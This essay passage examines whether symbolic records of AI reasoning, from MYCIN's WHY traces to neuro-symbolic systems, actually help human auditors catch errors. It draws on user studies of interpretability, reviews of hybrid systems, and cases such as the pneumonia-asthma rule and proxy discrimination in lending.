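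Written policies suit this method when they depend on amounts, dates and yes-or-no conditions. Laws contain many of these, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) proposes that language models extract and translate legal text while independent symbolic constraints check the results. But laws also use words like "reasonable" and "good faith", and the EU's AI Act requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation. A programmer can create a symbol called `clear_explanation` and write valid rules with it, but someone still has to decide whether a particular explanation is clear. A system could leave such symbols blank until a named official fills them in, so the record shows who made the judgement.

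Arguments in ordinary prose are harder still to check, because they have no fixed set of rules. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each step of a language model's written reasoning into first-order logic and identifies the premises it needs. This can expose a step that doesn't follow. If a model argues that a landlord acted in bad faith because the repairs took three weeks, the method can identify the unstated premise that three weeks is too long. The landlord and the tenant may still disagree about that premise, even if they agree on every step of the logic.

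## Whether people find more errors with a symbolic record

Stating the premise that three weeks is too long for repairs helps the landlord only if someone reads it and objects. To measure whether a record helps readers, researchers can give one group a system's answers with the record and another group the answers alone, then count how many wrong answers each group catches. They can also ask both groups to predict what the system will do with a new case.

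Verdicts on right and wrong answers need separate counts. Suppose two auditors each check the same 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong.

| | Wrong answers caught (of 10) | Right answers rejected (of 90) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the record | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| With the record | 4 | 2 | 92 |

The auditor with the record gives more correct verdicts but catches fewer errors, because the record makes this auditor more willing to accept outputs, whether or not they are correct. If a study reported only the last column, the record would appear to have helped.

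### Records too large to work through

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take an input and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. Lipton argues that, by this standard, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a person can work through the two-neuron network that decides whether exactly one input is on. In a list of 500 rules joined by "else if", each rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed, so checking a case decided by the last rule means checking 499 other conditions first. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) similarly counts a single artificial neuron as simulatable, but not a system with too many rules.

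A large model can still make each decision in a few steps. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endings, but each case passes through only 20 questions. A loan applicant rejected by the tree can check that decision in a few minutes. A regulator who wants to know whether the tree ever rejects anyone for a forbidden reason can't read a million endings, but can use a program to search them. Language models have no similarly short path to check, since the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token.

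Long rule sets have another advantage, which Lipton calls *decomposability*. Each part has its own meaning, so a lawyer can compare one rule with the law without knowing the rest. But the parts can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. A reader who saw a positive weight might conclude that the vaccine causes flu, when the weight is positive because the people most at risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

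### What MYCIN could explain

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics. When it asked a doctor for information, the doctor could type WHY. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reproduces one such session. MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer helps determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY leads to the question of whether the patient takes corticosteroids, and a third leads to rule 543, which lists the bacteria to suspect when a patient on steroids has bacterial meningitis.

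MYCIN kept an accurate record of its reasoning, and doctors could ask for it at any point. Clancey found the record's limits when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule was: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." MYCIN could report that it had applied the rule, but it had no record of the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth.

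A reader who doesn't know the reason for the rule can't tell when to break it. Doctors now give doxycycline, a drug in the same family, to children of any age with Rocky Mountain spotted fever, because the disease can kill and short courses don't appear to stain teeth. An auditor with only MYCIN's trace would mark that prescription as an error.

Other parts of the trace looked more meaningful than they were. MYCIN tried rules in the order people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, it did so because rule 535 came before rule 543, and a student looking for a medical reason would not find one. Rule 543 also gives *E. coli* a certainty of 0.4, which many readers would take for a 40 per cent chance. According to Clancey, such numbers generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment. Someone who compared the 0.4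 with a hospital's infection statistics could easily report a mistake that wasn't there.

A developer can add reasons to the rules, but the reasons may be hard to get. Clancey found that doctors often couldn't explain why rules they believed and followed were correct. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that novices may need the reasons even if experts don't. For example, MYCIN's rule for combining two antibiotics against a serious infection doesn't mention that each makes the other more effective. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, ten years after the original article, Clancey (1993) no longer thought that such reasons documented why a rule was correct, only that they helped people understand later why someone had written the rule, and improve it.

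MYCIN's developers designed it to explain itself so that experts would be more likely to accept it, rather than to catch errors (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, *Methods for Generating Explanations*). In a 1979 evaluation, specialists rated MYCIN's treatments for ten meningitis cases above those of Stanford's faculty. The evaluation tested MYCIN's advice but not whether its explanations would help a doctor notice bad advice.

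### Experiments with readers

The best evidence for readable models comes from tests of how well people can predict a model's output. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), 1,000 people worked with decision trees, logistic regression models (weighted sums that yield a probability) and small neural networks. They worked out each model's output for one input, then its output after a slight change to that input. On both tasks, they did better with trees than with the other two types of model. They did better with logistic regression than with the networks only on the second task, perhaps because those two types looked very similar on the page. Accuracy fell as the number of operations grew, as we would expect from Lipton's argument.

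Isaac Lage and colleagues studied length more closely in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019). They gave people sets of rules about the diet and medicine of imaginary aliens, and varied the number of rules, the length of each rule and the number of newly defined concepts. Readers took longer as the rules grew more complex, and new concepts slowed them the most, but the effect on accuracy was much less clear. These results complicate the common advice, repeated in Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano's *Symbols and Neurons*, to group conditions into larger concepts because people can hold only about seven items in mind. Grouping probably helps readers who already know the concept, as doctors know "immunosuppressed", and slows those who have to learn it first.

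People also seem able to use only a limited number of concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023), Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues put the limit at 32 or fewer, based on studies with participants. Some methods for explaining image classifiers use hundreds of concepts.

Predicting what a model will output and noticing when it is wrong are different skills. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated what flats in New York had sold for, with help from a model. Everyone who had the model saw the same flats and the same predicted prices, but only some saw the formula behind the prices. The formula used either two or eight features of the flat. The two-feature formula started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom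 and $1,000 for each square foot.

In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula were best at predicting the price the model would give. But on ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw no formula and knew only that the model used eight properties of each flat. They would have done better to follow it, because the model was more accurate than they were.

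Participants then saw a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula doesn't account for the ratio of bedrooms to bathrooms, so its price for this flat is $638,000 higher than for a slightly larger flat with one bedroom and one bathroom. Everyone who had the model guessed too high, and those who could see the formula stayed closer to its inflated price than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices divided by ten to match the rest of the country, gave the same result.

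Two further experiments examined the cause. When people wrote down their own estimates before hearing about the model, seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the last experiment, some participants saw a red message saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't get the message, people shown the formula did worse, as before. People who got the message corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a statistically significant difference.

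Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula overloaded people with detail and drew their attention away from the flat. The results fit this, although the experiments didn't measure attention directly. Nothing in the formula showed that three bathrooms are odd in a one-bedroom flat, so people also had to know that already and think of it at the right moment.

The researchers had found the weakness by reading the same formula. They saw that it added a large amount for each bathroom and invented a flat to exploit this. The readable model helped people looking for its faults but hindered those pricing one flat after another. An organisation could therefore have auditors study the rules separately from individual cases, and give their own answer to a case before they see the system's.

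The participants were ordinary people, and the formula was a weighted sum for a single neighbourhood. Trained auditors with a chain of rules might do better. Explanations in words have a similar problem. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI's advice on questions from law school admission tests and on whether reviews were positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right, and people given explanations answered no more accurately than those who saw only how confident the AI was.

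Explanations help people catch errors when checking the explanation is much easier than solving the problem. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). An AI suggested an exit, and participants could accept its answer or find the way out themselves. On hard mazes, highlighting a route to the exit made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, because following a line takes far less effort than searching a maze. The route made little difference on easy mazes, where people could find the exit quickly without it.

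This may also explain why Vatsa and colleagues found a large gain in accuracy among people reviewing access policies, the strongest result for a hybrid system. The reviewers could compare the tool's short description of the allowed requests with what they wanted to allow, without working through the policy's logic.

By the same reasoning, a path through a knowledge graph should help if the reader can check each link. A reader who sees that a system inferred who Niall Ferguson's wife is from the child they share can object at once that parents of the same child needn't be married. A reader can't check a thousand-step proof so easily, although a program can. Corrections to the concepts in a concept bottleneck model fall in between. A doctor may easily see that a tumour's grade is wrong, but can't see how correcting it will affect the rest of the calculation.

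### What reviews of hybrid systems count

Most papers on hybrid systems don't include experiments of this kind. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, searched Google Scholar and ResearchGate and classified 191 studies from about ten years. For each system, they asked whether a person can read the form in which the network passes information to the symbolic part, and whether a person can follow how the system reaches its decision.

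| What a person can read | Studies |
|---|---|
| Little of the intermediate form or the decision process | 74 |
| Part of both | 110 |
| All of one of them | 3 |
| All of both | 1 |
| All of the decision process, with network and logic sharing one form | 3 |

The first two groups contain 96 per cent of the studies, and Zhang and Sheng conclude that the gains in explainability are "less evident than imagined". These ratings are their own judgements from reading the papers, and a system with a low rating may still be useful to an auditor. One system in the lowest group, by Marconato and colleagues, applies explicit rules to concepts that a network has learned. Zhang and Sheng put it there because nobody can inspect how the network arrives at the concepts, but an auditor could still read the rules and test the concepts on labelled pictures.

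Stan and colleagues published a larger and more systematic review in July 2026. They began with 49,836 records from four databases, covering January 2017 to June 2025. Removing duplicates and keeping only highly ranked journals and conferences left 3,749 papers, of which they included 273. Of these, 79 extract rules or other symbols from a trained network, 71 add symbolic knowledge during training, and 123 build the two together. Stan and colleagues describe studies with human participants as "comparatively rare".

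Stan and colleagues' choice of publications may partly explain this finding. They accepted conferences on machine learning, logic, language, vision and databases, but not CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, where many such experiments appear. They report that their general conclusions stayed the same when they dropped the ranking filter. Still, the finding is better evidence of what researchers who build these systems usually do than of how many user studies exist.

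Those researchers often judge readability themselves. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker reviewed 54 papers from 2021 to May 2023. According to Acharya's summary in *Neurosymbolic AI and Trustworthiness*, almost all the papers were about interpretability, one was mainly about fairness and one mainly about safety. Researchers often called a method interpretable without testing whether anyone could understand it or use it well.

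The tasks are another weakness. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, began with 172 papers on language and vision and found that researchers often invent small artificial tasks to suit the methods they propose. They consider such tasks unsuitable for comparing methods. The tasks are also a poor guide to auditing, because a record of two digits and their sum is far easier to check than one drawn from years of hospital notes.

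Stan and colleagues call symbolic records "governance-ready evidence". The description is reasonable as far as storage goes, since an organisation can number a rule, log when a system used it and compare this year's version with last year's. But it can do all this with a rule that is wrong. Stan and colleagues also recommend testing explanations with users or auditors where the stakes are high.

### Records in use

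A symbolic record changes an audit only if someone reaches a different decision because of it. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe the closest example, from medicine, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The neural networks were the most accurate, but a rule-learning program trained on the same data produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

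Doctors knew that it was dangerous to predict a low risk for asthma patients. Lipton explains that these patients did well in the data because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed treatment would have withheld the care that had kept such patients alive. The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients and chose a less accurate model that they could read.

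The rule came from a separate program that had learned from the same data as the network. It was evidence about that data, and it led people to suspect that the network had learned the same pattern, along with others no one had noticed. The people who caught the error were examining general rules before any hospital relied on them, much like the researchers who spotted the $350,000 bathrooms. They also knew enough medicine to see that the rule was absurd as a guide to treatment.

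Stan and colleagues tabulate examples from medicine, finance and robotics, but these are weaker evidence. A system for emergency diagnosis has "transparent triage logic", and a method for finding patterns in data gives "concise descriptors suited for audits". Others produce logs of the safety constraints that a robot obeyed. These entries describe the form of the explanation or its expected benefit. None reports that a record led an auditor to overturn a decision or an accident investigation to reach a different conclusion. Cycorp's count of the hospitals that use its software doesn't show this either.

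In finance, a record of each decision can also fail to show that a model is using forbidden information. Stan and colleagues give the example of a bank that forbids using postcodes in lending. Its model can get much the same information from property values and the types of local businesses. The record of every refusal would then list a permitted reason, and an auditor who read the records one at a time would find nothing wrong.

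Regulators look for such patterns by comparing many people. After customers complained in 2019 that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men, New York's financial regulator examined the bank's reasons in individual cases and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants. It found no unlawful discrimination. The bank's reasons could explain its decisions to the people who had complained, but only the comparison across applicants could show whether women got worse terms than men with similar finances. Symbolic records would make this comparison easier if they listed every fact behind each decision in the same form, because a program could then count those facts.
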